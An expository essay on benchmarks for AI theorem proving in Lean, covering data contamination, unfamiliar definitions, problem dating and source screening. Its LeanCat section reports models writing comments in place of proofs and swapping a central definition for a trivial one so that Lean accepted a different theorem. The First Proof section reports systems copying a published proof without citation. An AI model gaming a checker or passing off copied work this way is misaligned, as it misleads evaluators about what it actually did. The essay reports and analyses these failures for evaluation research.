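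The specialized provers do much worse on the Tao versions of problems with many local definitions, meaning those that come with the problem instead of from mathlib. On the 35 problems without any, the provers averaged 67.1% on the Tao versions and 68.1% on the mathlib versions. On the 34 problems with ten or more, they averaged 6.4% and 53.4%. The mathlib score also fell, so the problems with many definitions are somewhat harder in themselves, but that explains only about 15 points of the roughly 61-point drop on the Tao versions.

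Prompt length could be a cause as well as unfamiliarity, because problems with more local definitions have longer prompts, and long prompts can degrade a model's work whatever they contain. When Taylor and colleagues removed the definitions, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B dropped from 49.33% to 30.00%, and the other provers dropped by between 2 and 12 points. So the definitions were of some use to the models, which counts against the paper's suggestion that they can be harmful. But this trial doesn't separate length from unfamiliarity, because it removed both.

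Missing lemmas are a more serious alternative explanation. In one exercise, a property holds for some number *n*, and whenever it holds for *m* + 1 it also holds for *m*. The task is to prove that it holds for every number up to *n*. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B succeeded in 64 of 128 attempts with mathlib's natural numbers and in none with Tao's. The mathlib version includes many proved facts about addition and order, and automation that uses them. In the Tao version, the model first has to prove such facts itself.

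A student working through Tao's book would have many of these facts from earlier exercises. Taylor and colleagues included only what each statement needs to compile, and left for later work the question of what other material would be useful. Also supplying Tao's earlier lemmas would show how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar definitions and how much from having fewer results to build on.

The results by chapter suggest that ready-made library facts matter a great deal. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 35 more problems in the mathlib versions than in the Tao versions, and 27 of those 35 came from the set theory chapter, which supplies 64 of the 150 exercises. Mathlib has many elementary facts about sets, so some of the mathlib versions may need little more than a citation. In the chapters on real numbers and continuous functions, the averages for all the models were slightly higher with Tao's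 definitions.

One exercise, proving the squeeze theorem, had the opposite result. (The theorem is that a function trapped between two others with the same limit has that limit too.) DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved the Tao version, which uses the textbook ε–δ definition, in 2 of 128 attempts, and never proved the version that uses mathlib's filters. Two successes are too few to support much, but mathlib's definitions are clearly not more convenient for every proof.

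A model has help with a problem written in mathlib's terms even when the statement is new. The model may have learned how proofs with these definitions usually go, or mathlib may already contain the lemmas it needs. A high score on new application problems shows that a model can work with mathlib, but it would be a mistake to expect the same score in a project with its own definitions.

The size of the gap has probably changed since then, because these models date from 2025. According to Epoch AI, ProofBench's private test set has 100 graduate and advanced undergraduate problems, and models may search mathlib while they work. By October 29, 2026, four systems were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026). But that result is weak evidence of how well they handle unfamiliar definitions, and nobody has yet reported how such models do on the TaoBench pairs.

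### What an application benchmark leaves out

Someone who extends a formal library has to choose definitions that will be convenient later, decide how general each theorem should be, and prove the many small lemmas that make a definition usable. ProofNet doesn't test these skills, because its annotators have already written each statement and a proof counts if Lean accepts it, even if nobody could reuse any part of it.

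By design, ProofNet leaves out most of the theorems that build up a mathematical theory, which is in tension with its original motivation. Azerbayev and colleagues criticized competition problems because their solutions depend on a small set of elementary facts, while modern research draws on a huge body of theory. They cited the Lean definition of perfectoid spaces, objects from research-level arithmetic geometry, which depends on more than 3,000 other definitions and theorems. ProofNet tests whether a model can navigate and use a body of theory like that.

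More advanced statements don't necessarily test whether a model can build a theory. Lean's AI formalization leaderboard includes problems meant to be mostly beyond current public models, but its organizers say they aren't trying to measure the ability to write readable or reusable code. A submission only has to be correct, so a model that solved a problem with a long tangle of special cases would get the same score as one that built a good theory.

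Including theory-building theorems brings back the risk of training-data contamination that the preference was meant to address. Rute wanted benchmarks to focus on problems that people who work on theorem proving care about, and to avoid whatever the community plans to formalize, because the finished work would put the answers online. He also warned that unless a problem is new, its informal proof is probably in the training data, so a model would only have to translate that proof into a formal one.

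Meiburg answered that these three aims are "in pretty great tension", even two at a time. If formalizers care about a theorem, somebody will probably formalize it, and if mathematicians care about it, somebody has probably published a proof. He had trouble picturing a new problem that matters to the field but that nobody would want to formalize.

The exercise about groups of order 312 meets only one of the three aims. No one is likely to add it to a library, but it is of little use to formalizers, and its solution is online. An author who prefers applications in effect ranks staying out of the library above the other two aims. That is reasonable for a benchmark that has to last for years, provided readers don't take the score as a measure of how useful a model is to people building libraries.

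In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues chose 110 theorems, 93 of them from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, partly because Wikipedia's notability rules favor results that mathematicians care about. They searched for existing formal proofs and preferred theorems without any. They expect other people to formalize some of these theorems, so they mark those that have since been formally proved and plan to add 20 new statements every six months.

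These theorems are well known, so informal proofs of most of them must be public. Cao and colleagues use such proofs in one of their three test modes, where the model is given an informal proof to turn into Lean. Every model gets the proof in this mode, so one that remembers it from training gains little. In the mode that gives only the formal statement, a remembered proof would still help.

### LeanCat, a benchmark of abstract theory

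Category theory studies mathematical objects through the maps between them rather than through their elements, so one theorem can cover sets, groups and topological spaces. Few results in undergraduate or graduate mathematics are less like the order-312 exercise. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) chose category theory for *LeanCat* because they thought benchmarks such as ProofNet too often reward short tricks and computation over sustained work with abstract definitions.

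LeanCat has 100 theorems, mostly from standard textbooks. One of them is that the finitely presented groups, those that a finite list of generators and equations can describe, are exactly the "compact" objects among groups. Compactness is a condition on maps that also makes sense in many other settings. This theorem would be useful in a library because it lets people apply results from the general setting to groups.

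Three experts in category theory picked LeanCat's problems and checked Lean statements that language models had drafted. Where no model produced a correct statement, Lean experts wrote one at a three-day workshop. Many of the statements on limits are at the edge of what mathlib covers. Five problems on cocompletions, which enlarge a category by adding objects to it, require new definitions and then theorems about them. Justin K. Wang, one of LeanCat's developers, says some of the complete proofs take more than 1,000 lines.

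Xu and colleagues tested models from late 2025. With four independent attempts per problem and no search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 12 problems. They also built LeanBridge, a program that lets a model search mathlib, write a proof, read Lean's error messages and try again, for up to four rounds. GPT-5.2 solved 24 problems using LeanBridge. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model trained specifically for Lean, solved nine with 32 attempts per problem.

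Gemini 3 Pro solved 8 problems in four independent attempts, 12 when it could correct its proofs using the error messages, and 20 when it could also search the library. This suggests that the obstacle was often finding the right general result, and a benchmark of application problems can test that ability too.

Some of the failures came from tasks closer to theory-building. One problem needed a lemma that mathlib lacks, and the model tried to have Lean find it automatically. When that failed, it wrote comments in place of a proof. For another problem, a model replaced a central definition with a trivial one, so Lean accepted a proof of something other than the intended theorem. Xu and colleagues list both as recurring types of failure but don't report how often each occurred.

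They also emphasize how steeply the scores fall with difficulty. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 55% of the easy problems, 2.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Part of this drop comes from how they labeled difficulty. Half of each problem's difficulty score came from human ratings, and the other half depended on how many of the same five models had solved it with LeanBridge, so problems the models failed were more likely to count as hard. The labels don't affect the overall score of 12%, although Rute considered one to four attempts too few for a fair test.

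LeanCat doesn't follow ProofNet's rule about the library. When the benchmark came out, Rute noticed that its first item is a mathlib theorem. Rongge (2026), in *LeanCat benchmark (category theory in Lean 4)*, replied that a few easy items are deliberately taken from mathlib to test whether a model can navigate the library, and that most of the others require more than looking up a theorem. With only 100 items, a few lookups noticeably change a score of 12%, so it would help to report them separately.

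Even LeanCat tests only part of theory-building. It gives the model the theorem to prove and, for most items, the definitions, so the model rarely has to come up with a good definition itself. As in ProofNet, a solution counts as correct if Lean accepts it. Xu and colleagues hope to have the solutions merged into mathlib, where human reviewers would judge whether the code is worth reusing. But each merged solution would add a test answer to a library that developers use for training. Xu and colleagues plan to follow the current problems with others from more abstract parts of category theory.

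## What a library filter does not see: textbooks, solution manuals and web answers

A problem can be missing from every Lean library while its proof is on many web pages. Searching mathlib and preferring applications to general theorems both make it less likely that a model has seen a problem's Lean code. Neither step covers ordinary mathematical writing, which makes up far more of the training data than Lean code does.

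Azerbayev and colleagues took ProofNet's items from eight textbooks and one competition:

| Subject | Sources |
|---|---|
| Analysis | Rudin, *Principles of Mathematical Analysis*; Pugh, *Real Mathematical Analysis*; Stein and Shakarchi, *Complex Analysis* |
| Linear algebra | Axler, *Linear Algebra Done Right* |
| Abstract algebra | Dummit and Foote, *Abstract Algebra*; Herstein, *Abstract Algebra*; Artin, *Algebra* |
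| Topology | Munkres, *Topology* |
| Examinations | Putnam Competition |

For years, students have worked through these books and posted their answers. Azerbayev and colleagues wrote only a few of the informal proofs themselves and adapted the rest from online solution manuals. So most items had a worked solution on the web before the benchmark existed.

The names of the Lean statements also point back to the books. The exercise about groups of order 312 is named `exercise_4_5_14` after its number in Dummit and Foote, and a page of solutions to that book would use the same number. Including the name in a prompt may give the model a hint about where the problem appeared in its pretraining data. Renaming the theorems would remove this hint.

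This is derivative overlap, and keeping ProofNet private would not have prevented it. Angulo and colleagues describe a benchmark built on public evidence as "contaminated upon creation". Of the five kinds of contamination in their classification, this was the only one for which they found no earlier name. Only 11% of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports they audited touched on derivative overlap, and none reported on it fully.

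### Which tasks a known proof affects

Contamination affects informal proving most, because the solution manual contains the answer. In formal proving, a model may only have to translate a proof it remembers into formal language, as Rute warned. For the order-312 exercise, it would still need the skill to find mathlib's version of the Sylow theorems and fit the arithmetic to it, but it would not have to discover a proof.

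A memorized proof helps little on an exercise that follows directly from a definition. But for the items that Azerbayev and colleagues chose because they demand creativity, finding the idea may be most of the difficulty. Derivative overlap can therefore make the hardest items much easier while barely changing the easy ones, so a benchmark's difficulty ratings may not hold for a model trained on the solutions.

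Translating statements or proofs into Lean is safer, because every model receives the informal text anyway.

In the reverse translation, from Lean into English, the textbook's sentence is the answer. Code-davinci-002 correctly translated 62.3% of ProofNet's formal statements into English but only 13.4% of the informal ones into Lean. Azerbayev and colleagues took this as evidence that translating into English is easier and that the model understood formal mathematics well. Both are plausible, since English allows looser wording than Lean. But a model that recognizes a famous exercise from its Lean statement can fill in the rest of the English statement from memory, and the experiment had no unfamiliar exercises for comparison.

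### Meiburg's completion test

In November 2024, Poiroux (2024) announced a corrected version of the ProofNet benchmark in *ProofNet fix*, a thread on the Lean community's Zulip server, and asked for comments. Participants went on to discuss whether language models had already been trained on ProofNet, and Alex Meiburg tried to find out by asking ChatGPT to complete one of the benchmark's records.

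The record concerns a positive number *r* and two points *x* and *y* that are a distance *d* > 0 apart in *k*-dimensional space, where *k* is at least 3. Meiburg's prompt stopped after "Prove that if 2r > d". ChatGPT completed the sentence with the claim that there exists a point *z* at distance *r* from both *x* and *y*.

Meiburg first thought this matched the dataset exactly, and he concluded that the model had memorized significant parts of ProofNet. He pointed out that his prompt had never mentioned *z*. Jason Rute asked whether ChatGPT might have searched the web. Meiburg thought not, because the answer came quickly and without links, and his free plan wasn't supposed to include search. He then noticed that the exercise asks for infinitely many such points, not just one, but he still considered the answer memorized.

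The evidence is weaker than he thought. The points at distance *r* from *x* form a sphere, as do those at distance *r* from *y*. The two spheres cross when 2r > d, so the condition in the prompt strongly suggests the conclusion, and *z* is the obvious letter to use after *x* and *y*. A model that knew some geometry could have written the same thing without having seen the exercise.

ChatGPT's mistake is also evidence that it was not reciting the text. The exercise requires at least three dimensions because it asks for infinitely many points. In a plane, the two circles cross at only two points, but in three-dimensional space the two spheres meet in a circle. A model reciting the text would probably have kept its most distinctive phrase. ChatGPT also changed the typesetting of the half it had been shown, splitting one formula into three, which would be odd if it were copying a memorized file.

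Even so, ChatGPT had very likely seen the exercise in training, since it comes from Rudin's book and ChatGPT was trained on the web. The test can't distinguish between a model trained on ProofNet, one trained on Rudin's book, and one that can guess how the sentence ends.

Poiroux replied that memorizing the informal statement would not show contamination by ProofNet, since the statements come from textbooks that ChatGPT may have trained on. He is right, and Meiburg's conclusion would not follow even if the completion had been perfect. Poiroux added that such memorization wouldn't matter for measuring formalization, where the real problem would be a model that had memorized the Lean versions. That is correct for translation into Lean, the use he had in mind, but not for proving, because a model that learned Rudin's exercises from the web probably saw solutions next to them. The day before,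 Poiroux had agreed that it might be too late to use ProofNet for testing provers, but he insisted that it wasn't too late for autoformalization.

The line is less firm now than it was in 2024, because developers have begun translating informal mathematics into Lean in bulk for training.

To test for the problem that worried Poiroux, Meiburg could have given ChatGPT a complete informal statement and looked for ProofNet's own Lean code in the answer. Poiroux estimated that more than 25% of ProofNet's pairs in Lean 4, the current version of the language, contained inaccuracies, and an answer that repeated an unusual one would have been especially strong evidence of memorization.

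### Taking the textbook away

Arnal and colleagues measured how much a published proof helps a current model. Each AutoformBench task normally comes with an excerpt from its mathematical source, including the informal proof. The researchers ran Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on all 341 tasks with and without this excerpt, keeping the Lean files, tools, budget and grading the same.

| Tasks | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
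|---|---|---|
| Solved with the textbook | 204 | 136 |
| Solved without the textbook | 200 | 133 |
| Solved both ways | 198 | 126 |
| Solved only with the textbook | 6 | 10 |
| Solved only without the textbook | 2 | 7 |
| Solved neither way | 135 | 198 |

Both models scored lower here than in the benchmark's main results, apparently because they ran at a lower reasoning effort.

The textbook made almost no difference to how many tasks the models solved, even though both consulted it on more than 93% of the tasks when they had it. The difference was not statistically significant for either model. Opus solved eight tasks in only one of the two conditions, split six to two. If the textbook had no effect, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. The textbook didn't lead to shorter Lean code either. Among the 198 tasks that Opus solved both with and without it,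 the code written with the textbook was shorter in 99 cases and longer in 96.

Arnal and colleagues attribute this result to the strong mathematical knowledge of current models. This is reasonable, because a model that has already learned a proof gains little from being given it. The sources are also openly available, so the models could well have trained on them.

But the result doesn't prove that the models memorized those sources. They may have learned the theorems from elsewhere. Rouché's theorem, which compares the number of zeros of two complex functions, is in most textbooks on complex analysis, so a model can learn its proof without training on any particular set of lecture notes. The models may also be able to derive a proof from the precise statement and definitions, which the Lean files supply in both conditions.

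It is also possible that finding the argument was seldom the main obstacle. In a separate trial on 72 tasks, Arnal and colleagues left the textbook in place but removed the tools that let a model run and check Lean code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved four tasks, down from 43 or 44 in each of three runs with all the tools. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved one, down from between 36 and 38. A proof in English was of little use to a model that couldn't test its Lean code. If writing the code is most of the work, removing the English proof will have little effect, whether or not the model remembers the proof.

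In individual runs, the textbook helped Opus on one task and hurt it on another. With the book, Opus proved Rouché's theorem by following the book's steps. Without it, Opus built the tools for counting zeros but never made the final connection to the winding number, which counts how often a curve goes around a point. If Opus had memorized the book's proof, it should not have needed the book. On a task about the singular value decomposition of matrices, the book's approach led Opus to drop an essential condition, and only the run without the book succeeded, using a different argument. But these are single runs, and chance affects the results. When Arnal and colleagues ran Gemini three times under identical conditions, its results differed on three of 72 tasks.

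An informal proof made a much larger difference in an experiment by Cao and colleagues. On 20 theorems from their benchmark, Live Lean Triathlon, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% when given an informal proof and 40% when given only the formal statement. These theorems are well known, so many of the proofs were probably in the model's training data.

The quality of the proofs may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues wrote theirs for the purpose, tested them on an AI agent, and split an argument into smaller lemmas where a gap or ambiguity made the agent fail. Such a proof is easier to translate than a page of lecture notes, and probably much easier than one the model has only partly memorized. Claude also tended to stop early. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept going for longer and eventually solved more theorems from the bare statements than Claude did with a formal outline of the proof. A proof in the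 training data is therefore not equivalent to one in the prompt, and a benchmark author can't assume that every published proof gives the answer away.

### Rules about the source

Anyone testing whether models can find proofs has to check a problem's source as well as the formal library. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating any text that a web crawler could have reached as compromised, so nobody has to prove that a particular model trained on a particular page.

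They advise benchmark authors to avoid data that appears on the internet together with its solution. For example, if the task is to judge whether an Amazon review is positive, the star rating beside the review gives the answer. For any item taken from the web, they want the author to publish its source page, so that others can check it, and to discard the item if the page helps significantly in solving it. This applies even when human annotators wrote the official answer, because the page can still contain useful information.

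ProofNet fits that last case. Annotators wrote the Lean statements by hand, but the solution manuals contain the arguments. Applied strictly, the rule would exclude most of ProofNet from any test of proving, but not from a test of translating statements into Lean. Following the rule also means losing good exercises, because benchmark authors find them in popular textbooks, and those are the books for which students post the most solutions. Even when a book prints no answers, solutions may be online, as they are for Dummit and Foote.

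An author therefore has to search for each problem. *AMO-Bench* (2025) checked its newly written competition problems for runs of ten words shared with existing datasets and searched the web for similar questions. It also asked experts whether they had seen anything like each problem in past competitions. A person can recognize an old problem with new names and numbers that a text search would miss.

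*HeuriGym* (2025) tests whether models can write programs that find good solutions to combinatorial optimization problems, such as scheduling. It screens out well-known problems with a rule that is easier to apply, keeping a candidate only if its most-cited paper on Google Scholar had fewer than 1,000 citations. This removes the standard textbook problems that almost every corpus contains. But a paper with 200 citations is just as public as one with 2,000, so the rule lowers the number of copies a model has seen without making it likely that the model has seen none. The rule may be enough for *HeuriGym*, where many problems have no known best solution to memorize, but it would work poorly for theorems with a single published proof.

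Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) went further in *First Proof Second Batch*, asking research mathematicians for problems they had solved but whose proofs had never appeared online or in any public forum. To exclude problems that a model could answer by citing a similar proof in the literature, the contributors also tested each candidate on several current models, using a service that didn't retain the data.

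This screening led to two rejections. One problem was rejected because a model's response immediately reduced it to a published result. For the other, a model's search found a reference from which the result followed quickly, and the contributor asked to withdraw the problem. Ten problems went into the benchmark and a smaller set into a separate public experiment. The search was worthwhile even though the contributors were experts in their own fields, since at least one had missed a relevant paper.

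One of the ten problems, Problem 2 (in discrete geometry), was still closely analogous to a problem that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already solved and published. Three of the four AI systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several solutions copied his terminology, labels and phrasing, sometimes line by line, and none of those cited the paper. The models in the preliminary check had failed to solve this problem, so the check had not revealed the similarity.

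The copying might not have come from training data. Abouzaid and colleagues gave the systems limited internet access during the test and let them fetch papers, so a system could have downloaded Schwartz's article. Either way, checking only whether a problem's own proof is public will miss this kind of overlap. It would help to ask contributors for their earlier papers on similar problems and compare the proofs before accepting a problem.

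*EULER* (2026), a paper on a multi-agent system for mathematical discovery, gives a rare measurement of how such screening affects results. It found 23 cases in its test material that contained substantial clues to the answer, then replaced 18 tasks and blocked five routes by which the system could have reached the clues. On the cleaned set, the system averaged 12.8 verified results over five runs. Putting the 23 cases back raised the average by 2.1, or about 16%. Most of the gain came from matching titles and from direct pointers to known counterexamples. The gain reflects both what models remember and what they can find during a run, so it doesn't measure training overlap alone.

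Angulo and colleagues also suggest writing items that require a model to combine several sources. An author might take an estimate from one paper and a construction from another, and ask for a consequence that neither paper states, so that no single page contains the answer. They don't test this idea, and the first rejection from *First Proof* shows how it could fail. Even if nobody has written down the answer, it may follow in one step from a result that is already written down.

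Many authors don't restrict where their problems come from and rely on the Lean version being new. For *FormalProofBench*, Ravi, Ying and colleagues (2026) took 200 problems from qualifying exams and standard textbooks, asked experienced Lean users to formalize them, and kept the benchmark private. They call it resistant to contamination because their Lean formalizations are unlikely to be in training data, but the underlying mathematics may still be there.

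One of their published samples comes from Amir Dembo's lecture notes on probability. It concerns a way of assigning sizes to sets such that the size of two disjoint sets together is the sum of their sizes. The sizes also shrink to 0 along any decreasing sequence of sets with nothing in common to all of them. The exercise is to prove that sizes then add up for infinitely many disjoint sets A₁, A₂, … as well. The usual proof takes three steps:

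- Let Bₙ be the union of all the sets after Aₙ. No point belongs to every Bₙ, so the size of Bₙ shrinks to 0.
- The size of the whole union is the sum of the sizes of A₁ to Aₙ, plus the size of Bₙ.
- As *n* grows, the last term vanishes and leaves the infinite sum.

Students learn this argument in a first course on measure theory, and a model has probably read it many times. The best model that Ravi and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 33.5% of the 200 problems. This low score is easier to interpret than a high one would be, because it shows that familiarity with textbook mathematics was not enough to write the Lean proofs.

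### Preferring problems with published proofs

The organizers of the Lean leaderboard for AI formalization want problems that are hard to formalize but usually not open, and they prefer those with a publicly available informal solution. According to the Lean project's instructions, the form for submitting a problem has optional fields for its source and for a proof sketch or reference. Jacovi and colleagues also want authors to document where an item came from, but their purpose is to let others throw out items with public solutions.

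The preference makes sense if the leaderboard is meant to measure whether an AI system can turn known mathematics into code that Lean accepts, because a published proof is then part of the starting material. The proof also shows that the problem can be solved and gives reviewers something to check the formal statement against. By November 2026, the leading entry on the Lean leaderboard, Axiom Math's Axiom Prover, had solved 264 problems. One was John Milnor's theorem that some seven-dimensional shapes are spheres topologically but not in the sense of calculus. Because Milnor published his proof in 1956, this success is no evidence that the system could have discovered such an argument, though it is good evidence that the system can formalize a difficult published one.

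The organizers also usually drop a problem if Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, can solve it in a single query. They do this to keep the problems hard, but it also removes some problems made easy by leaked Lean code or English proofs. The check works only for leaks that reached Aristotle, and the organizers acknowledge that it puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

However, a public proof can give some models an advantage, because it may appear many times in one model's training data and never in another's. Supplying the informal proof with each problem, as Arnal and colleagues do, reduces this advantage, and benchmark authors no longer have to find problems whose solutions aren't on the web.

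## Choosing problems by date

A benchmark author who needs problems without published solutions can use only items that first appeared after the tested model's training cutoff, instead of searching for copies. A search can miss a copy, but training data can't contain text written after it was collected. In *Lean-based advanced mathematics benchmark* (Bowler, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's Zulip server, Jason Rute said the best approach was probably to test on data that cannot have reached the model, which he described, using a term from physics, as past the model's "light cone".

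To apply the rule, the author dates the item, dates the model, leaves a margin between the two dates, and discards old material republished under a new date.

### Dating the item and the model

The parts of a benchmark problem can have very different dates. One Lean project from January 2024 formalizes the prime number theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1896. The Lean code is new to a model with a 2023 training cutoff, but many textbooks contain the proof in ordinary language. The project is therefore recent enough to test whether the model can translate a proof into Lean, but testing whether it can find a proof requires a new theorem or at least a new argument.

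Even the date of the Lean code can be wrong. Most Lean projects use Git, which records the date of each change, or commit. Git's "blame" command reports when somebody last changed a line, so moving or reformatting an old theorem makes it look new. *miniCTX* (Hu, Zhu and Welleck, 2024), a benchmark of theorems from Lean projects, uses the date each theorem first entered its project. It takes mathlib theorems only from commits that added theorems and did nothing else, which keeps out renamed and rearranged material.

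A project can also circulate before its first commit. In *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) built RLM25, a dated benchmark, from six projects and asked each project's authors to confirm that the first commit was also its first public appearance.

Dating the model is harder, because a developer may state a cutoff only to the month, and that cutoff may not cover text added in later stages of training. A model built on another also inherits the earlier model's training data. Rute and Poiroux (2024) discussed this problem for Llemma, a mathematics model built on Code Llama. Llemma's developers had kept ProofNet out of the data they added, but Rute pointed out that nobody in the discussion knew whether Code Llama had trained on it. Poiroux replied that Code Llama's cutoff was September 2022 and that he believed ProofNet came out in 2023, though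 he agreed that they couldn't be sure. He was dating ProofNet by its paper, but a first version had already appeared at a workshop in 2022.

For a model with downloadable weights, the release date is safer to use than the stated training cutoff, since weights released in 2023 can't have been trained on text from 2024. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues used the release date for Llemma. A company can update a hosted model without changing its name, so for OpenAI's GPT-4o the researchers recorded the exact version, dated May 13, 2024.

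The dates of the RLM25 projects show why a margin matters:

| Project | Statements | First commit |
|---|---|---|
| Carleson's theorem on Fourier series | 111 | October 20, 2023 |
| Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture (PFR) | 145 | November 13, 2023 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 56 | November 19, 2023 |
| Prime number theorem | 99 | January 9, 2024 |
| TLB, on information and probability theory | 124 | February 22, 2024 |
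| Fermat's Last Theorem for exponent 3 | 84 | March 22, 2024 |

GPT-4o's stated cutoff was October 2023. The Carleson project started on October 20 of that year, which could be before or after the cutoff, depending on when in the month the cutoff fell. All six projects had begun before OpenAI finished the version that Poiroux and colleagues tested, so the cutoff protects the benchmark only if OpenAI added no later text to the training data.

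The risk was probably smaller than these dates suggest, because contributors add most of a project's theorems in the months after its first commit. Poiroux and colleagues also looked for signs of contamination in the models they tested and concluded that it was unlikely.

### Five weeks of new mathlib theorems

*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) includes an early experiment with this rule. The researchers trained a language model with 837 million parameters to write Lean proofs, using data from mathlib. Their main test used 3,071 theorems held out at random from the library. In the five weeks between extracting the data and writing the paper, contributors added about 30,000 lines of code and 2,807 theorems to mathlib. The researchers used these new theorems as a second test, which they called future-mathlib.

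They also ran two methods that don't learn from data. The tactic `refl` proves a statement only if it holds directly by definition, for example because both sides of an equation unfold to the same expression. The other, based on mathlib's tidy heuristic, searches for a proof using a fixed list of tactics. Every method had up to ten minutes per theorem.

| Method | Random split | future-mathlib |
|---|---|---|
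| `refl` | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Search with fixed tactics | 9.9% | 21.8% |
| Best language model | 48.4% | 37.1% |

The model's score fell by 11 points while both simple methods scored higher than before, so the new theorems included more easy ones. Han and colleagues explain that people who add a definition to a library often also add routine lemmas that restate it in convenient forms, and `refl` can prove many of these immediately.

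Those lemmas make the drop in the model's score look smaller. The model proved 94% of the 328 new theorems that `refl` could prove, or about 308, but only about 735 (30%) of the other 2,479. The random split contains only about 34 such trivial theorems, so the model's score there stays at about 48% without them. Excluding the trivial theorems from both sets makes the drop about 18 points instead of 11.

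Han and colleagues attribute the drop to new definitions and concepts that were absent from the model's training data. At each step, the model received the current goal and the available assumptions, but not the definitions behind them. It could rely on the many proofs in its training data for an established object such as a group, but had to guess the properties of a newly defined object from the goal.

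The difference between 48.4% and 37.1% doesn't measure memorization. A model that had memorized no proofs would also do worse with unfamiliar definitions, as provers did on exercises written with Terence Tao's own definitions instead of mathlib's. The random split also ignored the order in which theorems entered the library, so a training proof could use a test theorem as a lemma. The model would then have seen how the theorem is used, but not how it is proved. Comparing new theorems that use only old definitions with those that use new ones would help separate these causes, but Han and colleagues don't report that comparison.

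Their experiment also shows that a model can name a theorem correctly without having trained on it, so a correct name doesn't prove memorization. They gave the model the statements of the new theorems and asked it for the names. Its first guess exactly matched the name in mathlib for 20% of the theorems, and one of its first 16 guesses matched for 30%. The model couldn't have seen these names, but mathlib names theorems in a regular way that a model can learn.

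### Supplying the new definitions

If unfamiliar definitions make new theorems hard, a benchmark can give the model those definitions. In miniCTX, each theorem comes with the code that precedes it in its file, including definitions, lemmas, proofs and comments. The benchmark has 762 theorems, half for validation and half for testing.

The dating rule depends on the source. Hu and colleagues assumed that models had already trained on mathlib and on SciLean, a library for scientific computing, so they took only theorems added to these libraries since March 2024. For the PFR project, which began in November 2023, and the prime number theorem project, which began in January 2024, they relied on the age of the whole project. They also included 90 theorems from the Lean companion to the textbook *How to Prove It* because its exercises build on earlier lemmas in the same file. A recent date on that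 Lean code would be weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the exercises, because students have been solving them on paper for years.

Hu and colleagues distinguish three levels of newness: the model may not have seen the proof, the proof and the code around it, or the entire project. A recent mathlib theorem guarantees only a new proof, because that proof may depend on definitions that have been in the library for years. It therefore mostly tests whether a model can find a new proof when the surrounding code is familiar. A theorem from a new project also tests whether the model can learn unfamiliar material from the prompt.

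GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the test theorems from the statement alone and 27.1% when it could also read the preceding code. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a much smaller model on a 2023 copy of mathlib. It solved 19.5% of the theorems when trained without preceding code and 35.9% when trained with it. On miniF2F, a 2021 set of 488 competition problems that need no project code, the scores were almost the same, at 32.8% without the code in training and 33.6% with it. A model can therefore score low on new theorems because it lacks information, not only because it lacks ability.

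The preceding code also contains proofs. Nearby proofs in a library are often very similar, so the prompt can give the model a template, much as contaminated training data would. In a trial on one PFR file, GPT-4o solved 22% of the theorems when it saw earlier definitions and lemma statements, and 34% when it also saw the proofs. Every model gets the same template, so comparisons between models are still fair, but a benchmark meant to test original arguments should leave the proofs out.

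RLM25, which tests translation into Lean, does remove them. Its 619 items come from project blueprints, which are outlines that link each theorem, written in ordinary mathematical language, to its Lean version. Given only the English statement, GPT-4o produced an equivalent Lean statement for 1.5% of the items. When it was also given the preceding code without proofs, it reached 24.6%. The true figures are higher, because the program that checks equivalence recognizes only about half of the correct answers.

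One comparison in this paper looks like evidence that GPT-4o's lead over Llemma 7B on ProofNet came from exposure to the benchmark in training. On a corrected version of ProofNet, the same program gave GPT-4o 18.5% and Llemma 7B 6.5%, but on RLM25 the two models were almost level, at 24.6% and 24.2%. Llemma's developers had excluded ProofNet from the data they added, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o trained on it.

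But the prompts also differ. The ProofNet prompts contained 12 fixed examples, while the RLM25 prompts contained a file of related Lean statements to imitate. Llama 3 8B scored 3.3% on ProofNet and 20.3% on RLM25, so the context seems to help weaker models most. That would explain the narrower gap without memorization.

### Pull requests and unfinished proofs

Gao and colleagues left a longer margin than Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues did. To test their LeanSearch v2 tool, they needed theorems that were new both to the model writing the proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to the search tools it would use. They took 69 theorems from mathlib pull requests, which are proposed changes that maintainers review before merging them into the library. Maintainers merged all of these more than six months after Claude's cutoff, and after the date of the mathlib copies that the search tools covered. Otherwise,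 a tool could have returned the theorem it was supposed to help prove.

The margin is useful because pull requests are public during review. If a review takes four months, the code is online four months before the merge date. Six months should cover most reviews, though a proof that had a very long review could still have been online before the cutoff.

Gao and colleagues call this set MathlibMPR. Experts chose the theorems and left out trivial restatements, special cases and changes of notation, which avoids the many routine lemmas in future-mathlib. Of the 50 theorems with a suitable format, Claude proved two without a search tool and seven with the best mode of LeanSearch v2. It proved five with the next-best tools, only two fewer. The date applies only to the Lean code. One of the theorems is Kallenberg's "isolation of randomness" lemma in probability, and a model may well have read its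 proof in ordinary mathematical language.

*SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) uses proofs that nobody has finished. When Lean users write a proof in stages, they put the word `sorry` wherever an argument is still missing, and Lean lets them continue. In January 2026, *SorryDB* collected 5,663 of these gaps from 78 public repositories and tested provers on 1,000 of them. The best prover, an agent based on Gemini 3 Flash that could search mathlib and use Lean's error messages to revise its work, filled 30.3% of those 1,000 gaps. All the methods together filled 35.7%.

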